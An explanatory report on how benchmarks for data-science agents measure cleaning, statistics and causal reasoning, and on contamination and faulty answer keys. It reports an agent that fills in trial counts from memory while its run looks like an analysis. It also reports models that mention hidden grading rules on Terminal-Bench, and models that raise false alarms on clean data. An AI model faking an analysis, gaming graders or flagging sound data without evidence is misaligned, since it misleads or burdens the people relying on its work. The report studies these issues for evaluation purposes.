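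Naik and colleagues tested the effect of the set-up more directly by running one model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, in three scaffolds. In DSGym's scaffold, each of five attempts started from an empty workspace. In Naik and colleagues' own scaffold, the agent used a terminal and a file editor, and could reuse its code, notes and trained models in the next attempt. In the third, a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, regularly inspected the work, ran its own checks and reported problems. Neither model saw any Kaggle scores. The table gives the result of the best attempt for each contest.

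| Set-up | Easy: valid (%) | Easy: percentile | Hard: valid (%) | Hard: percentile | Hard: above median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGym's scaffold | 76.3 | 44.5 | 68.5 | 21.3 | 11.1 |
| Lasting workspace | 100.0 | 60.8 | 81.5 | 25.5 | 18.5 |
| Lasting workspace and reviewer | 100.0 | 69.0 | 90.7 | 36.1 | 33.3 |

On the easy contests, the new scaffold alone eliminated failures to submit and accounted for two thirds of the total gain in percentile. A low valid submission rate can therefore reflect the scaffold as much as the model. However, the experiment can't show which part of the scaffold helped, because the new version also had a much longer prompt, which told the agent to save its results, validate its models and try several kinds of model.

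On the hard contests, the new scaffold raised the percentile by only 4 points and the reviewer added almost 11. Most of the remaining weakness there seems to lie in how the agent worked. Naik and colleagues found that in 68% to 84% of attempts, the agent tried too few kinds of model or kept repeating nearly identical experiments. The agent fixed 83% of the faults that the reviewer found in submission files during the same attempt, but only 16% of those concerning a lack of variety in its models. (These rates come from a version in which the reviewer's list of checks stayed fixed.)

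Sometimes the agent could use a better method but did not try it until prompted. In a contest to find salt deposits in seismic images, it planned to mark each image as all salt or no salt. The reviewer calculated that even a perfect version of this method could score at most 0.52. The agent then switched to a neural network that classifies each pixel. Its first attempt reached the 10th percentile, and later attempts that built on it reached the 34th to 37th.

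The reviewer also caught errors that don't show up in the valid submission rate. In a speech recognition contest, a wrong file path made every test recording load as silence. The agent's code labelled all 158,538 recordings "unknown" and gave no error message.

### Results later in 2026

The new results on DSPredict come from Naik and colleagues rather than from tests of the strongest models. With their scaffold and reviewer, the average attempt by Qwen3-Coder-Next beat the median in 24.1% of the hard contests, compared with 14.3% for GPT-5.1 in January. The two percentages cover different numbers of contests, because Naik and colleagues counted all 54, using the public leaderboard where there was no private one. Medals remained rare, at 4.1% of attempts, and are a noisy measure. When the reviewer could not run code, the average percentile was lower, but the best attempts won five medals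 instead of three.

Progress on MLE-bench has been much faster. In DSGym's January results, the best medal rate on MLE-bench's Lite set was 22.73%, or 5 of 22 contests. *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) lists two specialised agents, ScienceFlow and MLEvolve, with average medal rates of 80.3% on the same set. The paper's own system, in which two models take turns working on a contest, reaches 78.2% across all 75 MLE-bench contests. These agents use far more elaborate scaffolds than DSGym's and run for 12 or 24 hours, so the rise reflects better search methods as well as better models. The rise also suggests that January's medal rates were far below what agents could achieve on Kaggle contests.

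DABStep scores show no such jump. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work* reports that most credible leaderboard entries score between 20% and 26% on the hard questions, including one that uses the newer GPT-5.4 and scores 22.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already scored 37.04% in DSGym. 59 of the hard answers can be recovered from public sources, so a high score from an agent with web access would need careful checking.

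No DSBio scores seem to have been published for models released later in 2026. The nearest evidence is *OmicsBench*, on which none of the 12 models came close to a perfect score. Their scores fell after the first part of each task and were lower on parts that depended on earlier answers. Each DSBio question is separate, so the benchmark would not reveal this weakness.

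## Which parts of data analysis are tested: cleaning, statistics and causal reasoning?

To answer a DSBio question, an agent has to pick the right cells, choose a method and interpret the output, but only the final answer earns credit. Most tasks in the other benchmarks work the same way, so agents may need a skill in hundreds of tasks without getting a separate score for it. Someone who wants an agent only to clean survey data therefore learns little from the total score, which comes mostly from other work.

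### Cleaning

Data cleaning means finding and correcting faults such as duplicate rows, impossible values, inconsistent spellings and missing data. Of the four benchmarks, only DataSciBench scores it separately. Zhang and colleagues use five kinds of check. One, which they call data cleaning completeness, compares the number of rows or columns left after cleaning with the reference. Others measure the shape of the table, the share of filled cells or the range of normalised values.

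A row count is a weak test of cleaning. Suppose a table has 1,000 rows, 40 of them duplicates. Correct cleaning leaves 960 rows, but an agent that deletes the last 40 rows also passes, even though most of the duplicates may still be there. The check can also reject good work. If 30 rows lack an age, the reference solution might delete them while an agent fills in the median age. Either choice can be reasonable, but the agent fails because its table has 30 more rows than the reference.

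Researchers who build cleaning tools usually compare individual cells instead. *TabClean* (2026), for example, reports cell-level precision, recall and F1 on rows set aside for testing. If a table has 100 wrong cells and a program changes 80 cells, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67. A program that deleted the wrong 40 rows would score badly on these measures.

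Cell-by-cell scoring requires a correct version of the table, and the errors in the usual test tables can be unrealistically easy to fix. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) lists the errors in several of these tables. In a table of US hospitals, 509 cells each have one character replaced by an x, and 219 of those cells are in columns that identify the hospital. The data come from a public registry, so a language model might restore a hospital's name from memory. In a table of craft beers, the errors include state names attached to city names and percent signs added to alcohol levels. A single rule can correct hundreds of errors like these, which is seldom true of messy files from real offices.

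DSGym tests cleaning mainly through DAEval. Hu and colleagues count 45 of DAEval's original 257 questions that involve data preprocessing and 35 that involve finding outliers. The questions usually come with constraints that fix the method, so they test whether the agent can carry out a cleaning step, but not whether it would notice the need for one.

*DiscoveryBench* comes closer to real work in this respect. Its reference analyses contain more than 500 instances of data preparation, such as cleaning, removing duplicates and combining files, and the agent has to work out which steps to take. But because only the final hypothesis is scored, an agent that leaves duplicates in may still correctly find a positive relationship and get full credit. In the synthetic tasks, the noise affects each value independently, so every row keeps enough true data to be useful. An agent could probably skip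 cleaning in many of these tasks and still find the pattern.

### Tables with planted errors

*Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) tested whether language models could use Python to repair deliberately corrupted training data. A fixed program then trained a predictive model on the repaired data, so any improvement in its predictions came from the cleaning. The language models reduced the damage in two of three datasets but never recovered all the lost performance. They could fix errors visible in a single value or row, but struggled with shifts, trends and biases that spread over many rows. Such faults are harder to find because each value can look plausible, as when a thermometer reads two degrees too high for a month.

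That experiment always involved faulty data, so it could not show whether the models would leave good data alone. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on both faulty and good data. The first of its three levels is about whether data are fit to use, and has 79 tasks based on public datasets from eight areas of the life sciences. Sixty-four tasks contain a planted problem, such as duplicate rows, impossible values or a sample labelled with the wrong sex. Eight use clean data. The other seven are boundary cases, in which something looks suspicious but is not a fault. In one, a blood sample differs sharply from the rest because the patient had severe COVID-19, and the agent should keep it.

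The clean and faulty versions of a table come with identical instructions, so the agent cannot tell from the wording whether there is a problem. On a faulty table, the agent earns some credit for noticing the problem, more for diagnosing it correctly and full credit for also taking suitable action. On a clean table, it earns full credit for accepting the data and loses credit for reporting a problem without evidence.

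| Model | Level 1 score | Credit on tasks with a challenge | Credit on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1 | 91 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.3 | 84 | 71 |
| GLM-5.3 | 83.5 | 87 | 54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.1 | 79 | 46 |
| Kimi K3 | 77.7 | 82 | 62 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.0 | 73 | 58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9 | 77 | 54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.4 | 46 | 25 |

(The last two columns come from a separate summary of the grading records, so they do not average exactly to the score.)

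The models earned a perfect score in 60.8% of all attempts, but they correctly accepted clean data in only 19 of 64 cases. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest score, accepted one of its eight clean datasets, while Claude Opus 5 accepted five. The difference between those two models could be luck, since a gap at least this wide would occur about one time in eight if they were equally likely to accept clean data. The low rate across all the models is less likely to be luck.

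This problem has little effect on the overall score because each subject area has only one clean dataset among its nine or ten tasks. A model that raised a false alarm on every clean dataset would lose at most about 10 points. False alarms could matter much more in a laboratory. Suppose half of the lab's tables are sound, and an agent catches 90% of the faulty ones but accepts only 30% of the sound ones. For every 100 tables, it would raise 45 correct alarms and 35 false ones, and someone would have to check all 80.

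Some of the false alarms may have been reactions to real oddities, since even good experimental data contain unusual samples, but deciding which oddities matter is part of the skill. None of the four older benchmarks has matched clean tables like these, so an agent that cleans too aggressively loses points only if this changes a checked result.

### Statistics

DAEval mainly tests statistics. Of its 257 questions, 90 involve summary statistics, 72 correlation and 64 the distribution of values, and a question can belong to more than one group. In one question about the Titanic file, the agent has to calculate each passenger's family size by summing the number of siblings and spouses aboard and the number of parents and children, then find the Pearson correlation between family size and fare. The constraints forbid any further cleaning, and the reference answer is 0.21.

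A statistician given the same file would have to decide, for example, whether to use a rank-based measure, because a few very expensive tickets might distort a Pearson correlation, and whether each fare is the price for one person, because families may have travelled on a shared ticket. The question either settles or ignores these decisions, so it tests only whether the agent can turn precise instructions into code. GPT-4o's high score on DSGym's cleaned version suggests that a model from 2024 could already do that reliably.

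QRData, the other general statistics set in DSGym, covers both statistics and causal reasoning. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected its 411 questions, with data sheets, from textbooks, online courses and academic papers for *Are LLMs Capable of Data-based Statistical and Causal Reasoning?* *DiscoveryBench* describes them as well-defined, mainly textbook questions, most with a single numerical answer. As in DAEval, only the answer is scored. GPT-4 had the best result in 2024, with 58% correct.

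DataSciBench has a separate score for the accuracy of data exploration, which depends on matching a reference. Analysis in DSBench is mostly financial modelling, with little formal statistics.

The choice of method matters most in *DiscoveryBench*, where the reference analyses range from simple statistical tests to mixture models, which split data into overlapping groups. However, the benchmark doesn't score that choice separately. The agent that studied South American fish used an overly simple analysis, but it lost its points because its conclusion was false.

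### Causal reasoning

A causal claim is about what would happen to one quantity if somebody changed another, whereas a correlation only describes how the two vary together. Some hypotheses in DiscoveryBench are worded causally, but the most direct causal questions in the four benchmarks are those DSGym takes from QRData. Many of these ask which of two variables causes the other.

*AIRepr* (2025), a study of whether other analysts can reproduce the work of language models, gives the wording of these questions. The agent answers "Which cause-and-effect relationship is more likely?" by choosing from three options: the first variable causes the second, the second causes the first, or there is no causal relationship. Another version adds a fourth option, that the variables influence each other.

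The data often cannot settle the matter. Suppose two variables, X and Y, both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. At least three different mechanisms could have produced them:

| Mechanism | Equations | Effect on Y of raising X by 1 in an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | Y = 0.8X + noise with variance 0.36 | 0.8 |
| Y causes X | X = 0.8Y + noise with variance 0.36 | 0 |
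| A hidden variable Z causes both | X = √0.8 Z + noise, Y = √0.8 Z + separate noise, each with variance 0.2 | 0 |

If Z and all the noise are also normal, the three mechanisms produce the same distribution of X and Y, so even a million rows would not help an analyst choose between them. An experiment that changes X would at least show whether X affects Y, because Y responds to such a change only under the first mechanism.

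The shape of the data sometimes gives a clue about which column is the cause. If the relationship is curved, for instance, a model that predicts the cause from the effect tends to leave errors that depend on its input. But using this clue requires assumptions about noise and hidden causes that the two columns alone cannot fully confirm.

So the answer key for such questions usually needs another source. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) describes a well-known collection of cause-effect pairs, such as altitude and temperature. For many of the pairs, nobody could run an experiment to find the true direction, so the researchers chose pairs whose direction was clear from the meaning of the variables and how the data arose. They also accepted that hidden common causes and selection bias might explain part of each correlation.

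A language model can use the same background knowledge to answer that altitude affects temperature without looking at any measurements, and a human analyst would do the same. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model can analyse causes in data, though it is good evidence that the model knows something about the world. Liu and colleagues found that the models of 2024 had causal knowledge from their training but could hardly combine it with the data they were given.

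Background knowledge does not make every question easy. *Causal Agent based on Large Language Model* (2024) cites earlier work in which language models identified the causal direction between two variables with up to 97% accuracy, depending on the prompt. The paper's own agent, GLM-4-Plus with causal analysis tools, scored 57.3% on QRData, compared with 27.2% for random guessing. The 97% and 57.3% scores come from different questions, and QRData may include less familiar variables.

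Renaming the columns X and Y could separate knowledge from analysis. If accuracy then fell to the level of guessing, the earlier answers must have depended on the names. But for many pairs, the best answer would then be that the data do not determine the causal direction, and neither set of options printed in *AIRepr* includes that answer. The option of no causal relationship is a stronger claim.

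Analysts more often know which variable would affect the other and want to know by how much. Suppose a school offers tutoring that raises every student's test score by 5 points. Without tutoring, weak students would score 50 and strong students 70. Of 100 weak students, 80 take the tutoring, while only 20 of 100 strong students do. The tutored students average 59 and the others 66, so tutoring appears to lower scores by 7 points in a simple comparison. Comparing tutored and untutored students within each group gives the correct gain of 5 points.

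The code for the simple comparison could be flawless, because the error is in identification, the choice of a research design that can isolate the effect. Estimation is the calculation that follows. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) is designed to score these two steps separately, with 173 questions about 138 real datasets, taken from 85 peer-reviewed papers and four textbooks. The usual method is to score a single number, such as the average effect of a treatment. If that number is wrong, a grader can't tell whether the research design was poor or a good design had a programming error. Two mistakes that cancel out can also look like a correct analysis.

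### What the four benchmarks leave out

All four benchmarks give the agent a question or a set of instructions. Nie and colleagues deliberately limit DSGym to the stage of research in which people test hypotheses against data. A manager who asks why sales are falling has not reached that stage, because an analyst would first have to make the question answerable by choosing the products, period and comparison.

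The benchmarks also supply the data files, so the agent never has to find a suitable dataset or extract one from a company's database. DSGym does not include charts, and they count for only a small part of DataSciBench's score. When Hu and colleagues interviewed professional analysts for DAEval, they recognised how important charts are, but left them out because a picture is hard to reduce to one checkable answer. DataSciBench includes report writing but does not score it separately. In DiscoveryBench, the report is a single sentence, and the judge does not consider whether a reader could use it.

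Two newer benchmarks fill some of these gaps. *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides data-science work into 433 skills, extracted from 6,510 Stack Overflow solutions. Its 344 tasks cover all of these skills. Of these tasks, 102 come from the business of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and the rest use public data. An average task requires 23.5 skills and has 493 MB of data, compared with 11.1 MB in DSBench and 0.8 MB in DataSciBench.

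Sun and colleagues score charts by comparing the plotted numbers and plot settings with a reference, which is far stricter than DataSciBench's check that an image file exists. They use other methods to score tables, predictive models and text.

The best combination of model and scaffold, Kimi K2.5 with OpenAI's Codex, scored 48.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 46.7% with Smolagents but only 31.6% with Codex, where it often stopped before producing a solution. Across all the agents, the weakest skills were aligning and merging data, making histograms, and processing and cleaning text. Data analysis, which includes summaries and statistical calculations, accounted for the largest share of failures.

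These skill scores are based on the judgments of a language model, which compared each solution with the reference and judged which skills had gone wrong, using the task's score as a guide. A skill that occurs mainly in hard tasks may therefore look weak even if agents usually apply it correctly. The scores are more useful for finding likely weaknesses than for measuring how well an agent performs a particular skill, such as merging tables.

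In each of the 275 tasks in *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026), the agent instead sees a Linux desktop and controls it with mouse and keyboard actions. It may have to download a dataset, write code in an editor, train a model or prepare PowerPoint slides. In one task, it has to compute an efficiency ratio for mobile phones from their battery power, talk time and weight, draw a bar chart of the group averages and name the best group.

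A program checks the results, and an agent needs at least 95% of the available credit to succeed. For charts, the program checks for features such as axis labels, titles and the right data. A language model also judges the output in about a tenth of the tasks. The table shows success rates for the best agent and for three people with training in the field.

| Stage of work | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) | People (%) |
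|---|---|---|
| Obtaining data | 47.82 | 73.91 |
| Exploring data | 64.88 | 90.76 |
| Preparing variables for a model | 56.75 | 91.89 |
| Modelling | 46.34 | 73.17 |
| Charts and reports | 42.42 | 78.79 |
| Evaluation and deployment | 66.67 | 83.33 |
| All tasks | 56.70 | 85.09 |

The agent trailed people most in charts and reports, by 36 points, and in preparing variables, by 35. Some of the other rows cover few tasks. The percentages for obtaining data are consistent with 11 and 17 successes out of 23, and those for evaluation with 8 and 10 out of 12, a gap of two tasks.

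Agents' trouble using the screen also lowers their scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only 9.21% of the tasks, but it is unlikely to be that bad at data analysis, since it had the best result on DABStep's hard questions among the six DSGym models compared earlier. Rahman and colleagues attribute 97% to 98% of the open-source agents' failures to trouble locating or using things on the screen. Raising the limit on actions per task from 15 to 50 increased GPT-4o's success rate only from 24.54% to 25.81%.

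The results for these two newer benchmarks don't include the strongest models of late 2026, so they probably understate what agents can now do. Their tasks also still specify what the agent should find out or produce. Framing a question is the only skill in the table below that none of these benchmarks tests. In the table, "own score" means a benchmark reports a separate result for the skill, and "final answer" means the skill affects the score only through an answer that depends on it.

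| Skill | *DiscoveryBench* | *DSBench* | DataSciBench | DSGym | More direct test elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | No | No | No | No | None of those discussed here |
| Obtaining data | No | No | No | No | DSAgentBench |
| Cleaning | Final answer | Final answer | Own score, partly from row counts | Final answer | DISCERN, level 1 |
| Statistics | Final answer | Final answer, little formal statistics | Own score for exploration | Final answer, in DAEval and QRData | AgenticDataBench, by a model's judgment |
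| Causal reasoning | Final answer, in some tasks | No | No | Final answer, mostly multiple choice from QRData | CausalReasoningBenchmark |
| Predictive modelling | Rarely | Own score | Own score | Own score | DSAgentBench |
| Charts | No | No | Own score, with little weight | No | AgenticDataBench, DSAgentBench |
| Reporting to a user | One sentence, checked for its content | No | Included, without its own score | No | DSAgentBench, together with charts |

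## How many tasks can be answered without opening the data?

A benchmark that scores only the final answer relies on agents needing the data files to find it. Nie and colleagues tested this while building DSGym by giving five leading models the questions from QRData, DAEval and *DiscoveryBench* without the data files. A model's score without the files is its no-data baseline.

Without the data files, accuracy fell by an average of 40.5% on QRData, 44.4% on *DiscoveryBench* and 86.8% on DAEval. These are relative falls, so a model that scores 60% on QRData with the files would score 35.7% without them (60 × 0.595), and a score of 90% on DAEval would fall to 11.9%. GPT-5 scored 30.5 on *DiscoveryBench* in AstaBench, and a 44.4% fall would reduce that to 17.0. This is slightly more than the best agent without feedback scored with the data in the 2024 preprint.

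Some of the accuracy that remains without the data is luck. Many QRData questions offer two, three or four options, so a model that picks at random gets many right. A no-data score on QRData should be compared with the score for random guessing, not with zero. DAEval mostly requires exact numbers, which are hard to guess, and its scores fell by far the most.

### Guessing and remembering

One QRData question is whether the variable "smoke" in the accompanying file, smoking.csv, is numerical or categorical. A model without access to the file correctly answered "categorical", on the grounds that such a column usually records whether somebody smokes. The same reasoning would have failed if the column had held the number of cigarettes smoked per day, which an analyst could check by opening the file.

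*Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) quotes another question, about a trial that randomly assigned 89 women with migraine to either acupuncture designed for migraine (43 women) or placebo acupuncture (46). The agent has to name the group with the higher percentage of pain-free women after 24 hours.

Nie and colleagues show a run in which the agent searched its folders for a data file and found only code. It then recognised the trial as a well-known case and typed in from memory that 10 of 43 patients in the treatment group and 2 of 46 in the control group were free of pain. Its code calculated these rates as 23.26% and 4.35%, and it answered "treatment group".

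The answer alone would be poor evidence of memory, because a coin toss would be right half the time and most people would expect a treatment to beat a placebo. The counts are much better evidence, because the question gives the group sizes but not the 10 and the 2. The run also looks like an analysis, so a rule that only required the agent to execute some code would not have caught it.

Nie and colleagues classify this as contamination, but the model may have learned about the trial from a textbook without ever seeing QRData. The usual checks look for text copied from the benchmark, so they would miss this kind of prior knowledge. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of search agents, also points out that broad background knowledge can include the facts a benchmark tests, even if the benchmark never leaked.

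*DiscoveryBench* has the same weakness because its real tasks reproduce published findings. A language model that has memorized the paper on South American freshwater fish could state its conclusion without fitting a statistical model.

It is hard to tell whether a model remembers a result or guesses it from the variable names. *DMCD* (2026) describes a method in which a language model helps work out which variables cause which, and includes a test for memorised answers. One of its datasets, from an industrial process, has a published causal diagram with neutral names such as X1 and X2. A model that drew nearly the right diagram from those names alone would probably be remembering it. *DMCD* found no evidence of such memorisation. The test doesn't work with meaningful names like "smoke", because they give the model clues about the diagram.

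### Why a refusal changes the result

Majumder and colleagues had already run a no-data baseline on the real tasks of *DiscoveryBench* in 2024. Each model had to guess the hypothesis from the question and a description of the dataset. The table compares the results with the same models' scores when they could write and run code on the files.

| Model | Without data | With data (CodeGen) | Relative fall |
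|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 15.5 | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 4.7 | 16.3 | 71% |
| Llama-3-70B | 11.5 | 12.1 | 5% |

GPT-4o scored zero without the data because it declined to guess. This made it appear to depend entirely on the data, while Llama-3 appeared to hardly use them. GPT-4o may have known as much as Llama-3 about the topics but been less willing to answer without evidence, which is a good quality in an analyst. The no-data score measures what a model can answer from the prompt only if the model tries to answer.

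Llama-3's equal averages with and without the files are also hard to interpret, because it may have solved different tasks each time. With the files, it may have gained some points through analysis and lost others when its code failed on tasks where a confident guess would have scored well.

A model can earn points on *DiscoveryBench* by guessing, partly because the question contains most of the answer. In the college-degree task, the model has to guess only the direction of the comparison, and a correct guess could earn partial credit even without the figures.

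Majumder and colleagues did not run this baseline on the synthetic tasks, where it would help to separate memory from guesswork. No paper reports the findings in those tasks, so a model that got them right without the data would have to be guessing. Its guesses might often be right, because a language model wrote the hypotheses.

The prompt matters for the same reason. DSGym's standard prompt for analysis tasks tells the agent to give a final answer only when it has enough evidence. Nie and colleagues don't print the prompt they used when they withheld the files. If it kept that instruction, some models may have declined to guess, and more questions would be guessable than they found. It would be more informative to tell the model that the files are unavailable, ask for its best guess, and report refusals separately from wrong answers.

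### The majority filter

Nie and colleagues used the no-data runs to clean the older benchmarks. They labelled a question shortcut-solvable and dropped it if at least three of the five models answered it correctly without the files. They had already checked every question by hand and removed the faulty ones. One faulty question had "L tibia pain causes L tibia pain" as both its first and second options and "No causal relationship exists" as its third. *AIRepr* counts 18 QRData questions with this defect. The manual check and the no-data filter together removed 39% of QRData's questions and 30% of DAEval's.

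To isolate the effect of the second step, Nie and colleagues compared scores on the hand-checked QRData questions before and after the filter. Every model they compared scored lower afterwards, by up to about 21% in relative terms. They conclude that a good part of the earlier scores could have come from shortcuts.

The filter also removes questions by luck. Suppose a question has three options and five models guess at random, independently of each other. The probability that at least three are right is

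10 × (1/3)³ × (2/3)² + 5 × (1/3)⁴ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁵ = 51/243 ≈ 0.21

so the filter would drop about 21% of such questions even if nobody could answer them without the data. The rate depends heavily on the number of options.

| Form of answer | Share removed by random guessing |
|---|---|
| Two options | 50% |
| Three options | 21% |
| Four options | 10% |
| Exact number | Close to 0% |

The smoking and acupuncture examples above both have two options. Models also don't guess independently, because they are trained on similar text. If all five models always made the same guess, the filter would remove 33% of the three-option questions instead of 21%.

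Removing questions that models happened to guess correctly doesn't make the remaining ones harder to guess, so a new model that picks at random will still get a third of the remaining three-option questions right. Nie and colleagues could reduce such removals by running the test twice, with the options reordered the second time, and dropping a question only if it fails both times. Under random guessing, that would lower the removal rate for three-option questions from 21% to about 4%.

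Selection also explains part of the fall in scores, because the filter keeps questions on which the models' expectations are wrong and drops many on which they are right. Suppose the models' shared expectations are right on 40 of 100 questions and wrong on the other 60. With the files, one model answers 80% of the first group correctly and 55% of the second, so it scores 65% overall. If the filter removes the first group, the model's score drops to 55%, a relative fall of about 15%.

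Shortcuts could cause that difference between the groups, but so could analyzing the data, because a calculation is easier to get wrong, or to "correct" by mistake, when its result contradicts common sense than when it confirms it. A human analyst might well show the same pattern. The 21% therefore doesn't estimate how much of a score came from ignoring the data.

Small open models lost the most, which Nie and colleagues interpret as a sign that these models rely more on shortcuts. This may be right, but measuring each loss relative to the model's original score exaggerates the difference. If the filter removes a third of the questions, and both a strong and a weak model score 30 points higher on those than on the rest, the strong model might drop from 70% to 60% and the weak one from 55% to 45%. Both lose 10 points, but that is 14% of the strong model's original score and 18% of the weak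 model's.

A training experiment provides some better evidence for their reading. Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 2,000 worked analyses that they had checked by running the code. The trained model takes more steps per task, and the filter lowers its score much less than those of other small models. This training seems to have reduced its need to guess. However, they generated the training questions from examples in QRData and DABStep, so the model may also have become better at QRData's style of question.

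### DSBench and DataSciBench

Nie and colleagues did not include DSBench or DataSciBench in this experiment, and there seems to be no published test of DSBench with the data withheld. Such a test would be simple to run on the analysis questions and could help explain why accuracy falls on the later challenges. The cases in those questions are often invented, as in the Excelstan election, so general knowledge should help less than it does on QRData.

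The test doesn't apply to the modelling half, because an agent can't predict an outcome for each row of a file it has never seen. The concern there is that a model may recognise a Kaggle competition and recall how the winners approached it.

*MLE-bench* (2024) tested whether recognising a task helps an agent. It rewrote the descriptions of all 75 of its Kaggle competitions to hide their source, removing the competition's name and all mention of Kaggle. GPT-4o, in a scaffold called AIDE, won medals about as often as it had with the original descriptions, when its rate was 8.5%. Recognising the description therefore doesn't seem to have helped it much. But only the descriptions were rewritten, and a model might also recognise a competition from its column names. A model that rarely won medals may also have been too weak to use what it remembered, so the result may not hold for the much stronger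 agents of 2026.

On DataSciBench, an agent without the input files could make up a table and save its outputs under the requested names. Some checks would pass, such as the one that only tests whether an image file exists. A run without the data would measure how many points an agent can earn this way. Leaked solutions are a separate risk, because most of the prompts come from BigCodeBench, which is public.

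Recent evidence from other benchmarks suggests that this risk varies greatly between models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, on 20 benchmarks that did not include the four data-science ones. The researchers let each model keep writing after it had answered a question and checked whether it produced other questions from the same benchmark. They counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question and its reference answer.

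ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a well-known coding test, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. When the researchers marked all leaked questions as wrong, ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. Like the majority filter, this adjustment is harsh, since a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. But the results show that testing one model for leaks doesn't establish whether another model has memorised the same questions.

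The same paper also tests finished agents by looking for mentions of grading rules that appear nowhere in the task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned such rules in 9 of 63 tasks and the older Kimi K3 in one. Researchers could apply the method to DataSciBench, which also grades files with programmed checks.

### Questions that need the file

A benchmark can use public data and still be very hard to answer without the data. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned public Kaggle notebooks into 68 long tasks, each with about 33 successive requests. GPT-5.4 scored 43.50 with the data and 1.72 without it, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 31.97 and 1.24, a drop of about 96% for both models.

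Two design features probably account for this. Most answers consist of several numbers, such as a ranked list with a score for each entry, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. The requests also change the original analysis, for example by moving a cutoff or returning to an earlier definition, so the notebook doesn't contain the answer. Refusals may have lowered the no-data scores here too, but even a model that always guessed would seldom be right.

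*SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez et al., 2026) instead adds a new pattern to a public table, such as one of house prices in California. In one type of task, a program alters the target column so that it rises and then falls as another column increases. The agent has to name the other column and say where the peak is. A second program checks that the pattern is visible in the altered table, and a third step computes the answer.

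Remembering the original table is not enough to answer such a question, although the column names may still offer hints. If the questions leak, the program can make new ones from the same tables. Six models from 2026, working with Python, found 83.8% of the planted faults in data quality but answered only 41.9% of the questions about how columns affect the target. An altered table may contradict facts about the world, so an agent that sensibly uses its background knowledge can lose points.

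Altering the data could also show whether an agent used the file. A no-data run shows only that a model can answer without the file, and the same model may well read the file when it has one. If somebody swapped the group labels in migraine.csv, an agent that read the file would answer "control group", while one that relied on its memory of the trial would still answer "treatment group".

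## Can the answer keys and the automatic judges be trusted?

An agent can analyse a file correctly and still get no credit if the answer key is wrong or depends on a choice the question left open. When Nie and colleagues checked QRData and DAEval by hand, they removed questions that were too vague to score and questions whose reference answers were incomplete or didn't match the question.

One of the removed DAEval questions asks whether countries that use different COVID-19 vaccines differ significantly in vaccinations per hundred people. The agent has to run a one-way analysis of variance, which tests whether several groups have the same average, and report a verdict and a p-value to four decimal places. The answer key contains only the verdict, "no". A scoring program has nothing to compare the p-value with, so it either rejects every complete answer or ignores the p-value and gives the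 point to any agent that guesses "no".

This question would be ambiguous even with a complete answer key. Many countries used several of the four vaccines it lists, and the prompt does not specify which group such a country belongs to. An analyst could count the country in several groups, drop it, or treat each combination of vaccines as its own group, and each choice would probably give a different p-value.

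Other faults let a model earn points without solving the problem. One QRData question has two identical options about tibia pain, and the answer key lists the third option as correct, so a model can pick it by elimination.

DSGym leaves out both questions, but published scores on the original DAEval and QRData still include them. A few bad answer keys also matter more as scores rise. On the 181 cleaned DAEval questions, Kimi K2 missed 13, GPT-4o missed 14 and GPT-5.1 at high effort missed 19. GPT-4o was released more than a year before GPT-5.1 and missed only five fewer questions, so a handful of doubtful keys could reverse their order.

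### Three answers marked wrong

Nie and colleagues print several wrong answers as examples of agents' mistakes. In three of them, the key is open to dispute.

The first is a DAEval question about the Titanic file. The agent has to delete every passenger whose cabin is missing, replace missing ages with "the median age of all passengers", and report the number of remaining rows and the median it used. Qwen3-Coder answered 204 rows, which matches the key, and a median of 28, where the key has 36.

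The prompt fixes which rows to delete, which statistic to use and what to report. It leaves open which step comes first. The median age is 28 for everyone in the file and 36 for the 204 passengers who remain after the deletion. (Most of those travelled first class, and first-class passengers tended to be older.)

Nie and colleagues call this a failure to follow instructions, because the task requires the deletion first. The prompt does describe the deletion first, but "all passengers" fits the agent's reading at least as well. There is a statistical argument for the key, since the missing ages still to be filled in belong to the remaining passengers, and 36 is a better guess for them. A careful analyst could defend either number and would mention the order of the steps in a report. The answer format doesn't allow such a note, and getting the 204 right earns no credit.

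The prompt in the second example, by contrast, leaves very little open. The agent has to compute the Pearson correlation between countries' happiness scores and "all other numerical variables", then identify the variable with the strongest correlation. Claude Sonnet 4 answered GDP per capita, with a positive correlation, but the answer key lists happiness rank, with a negative one.

The rank column orders countries by happiness score, so its correlation with the score is close to −1 regardless of what makes people happy. Claude left it out for that reason. By the question's wording, the key is right and Claude is wrong, unless a rank doesn't count as a numerical variable. But someone who wanted to learn about happiness would learn nothing from the reference answer. The best reply would give the literal answer, note that it is trivial, and name GDP as the variable most strongly correlated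 with the score after rank. DAEval can't reward this, and a model with good judgment may lose the point more often than one that runs the correlation without thinking about the columns.

The third example is the DSBio question about blood cells that are not in the file. The agent has to compute the Jensen-Shannon distance between gene activity in blood and in lung. This distance compares two probability distributions, P and Q, through their average, M = (P + Q) / 2:

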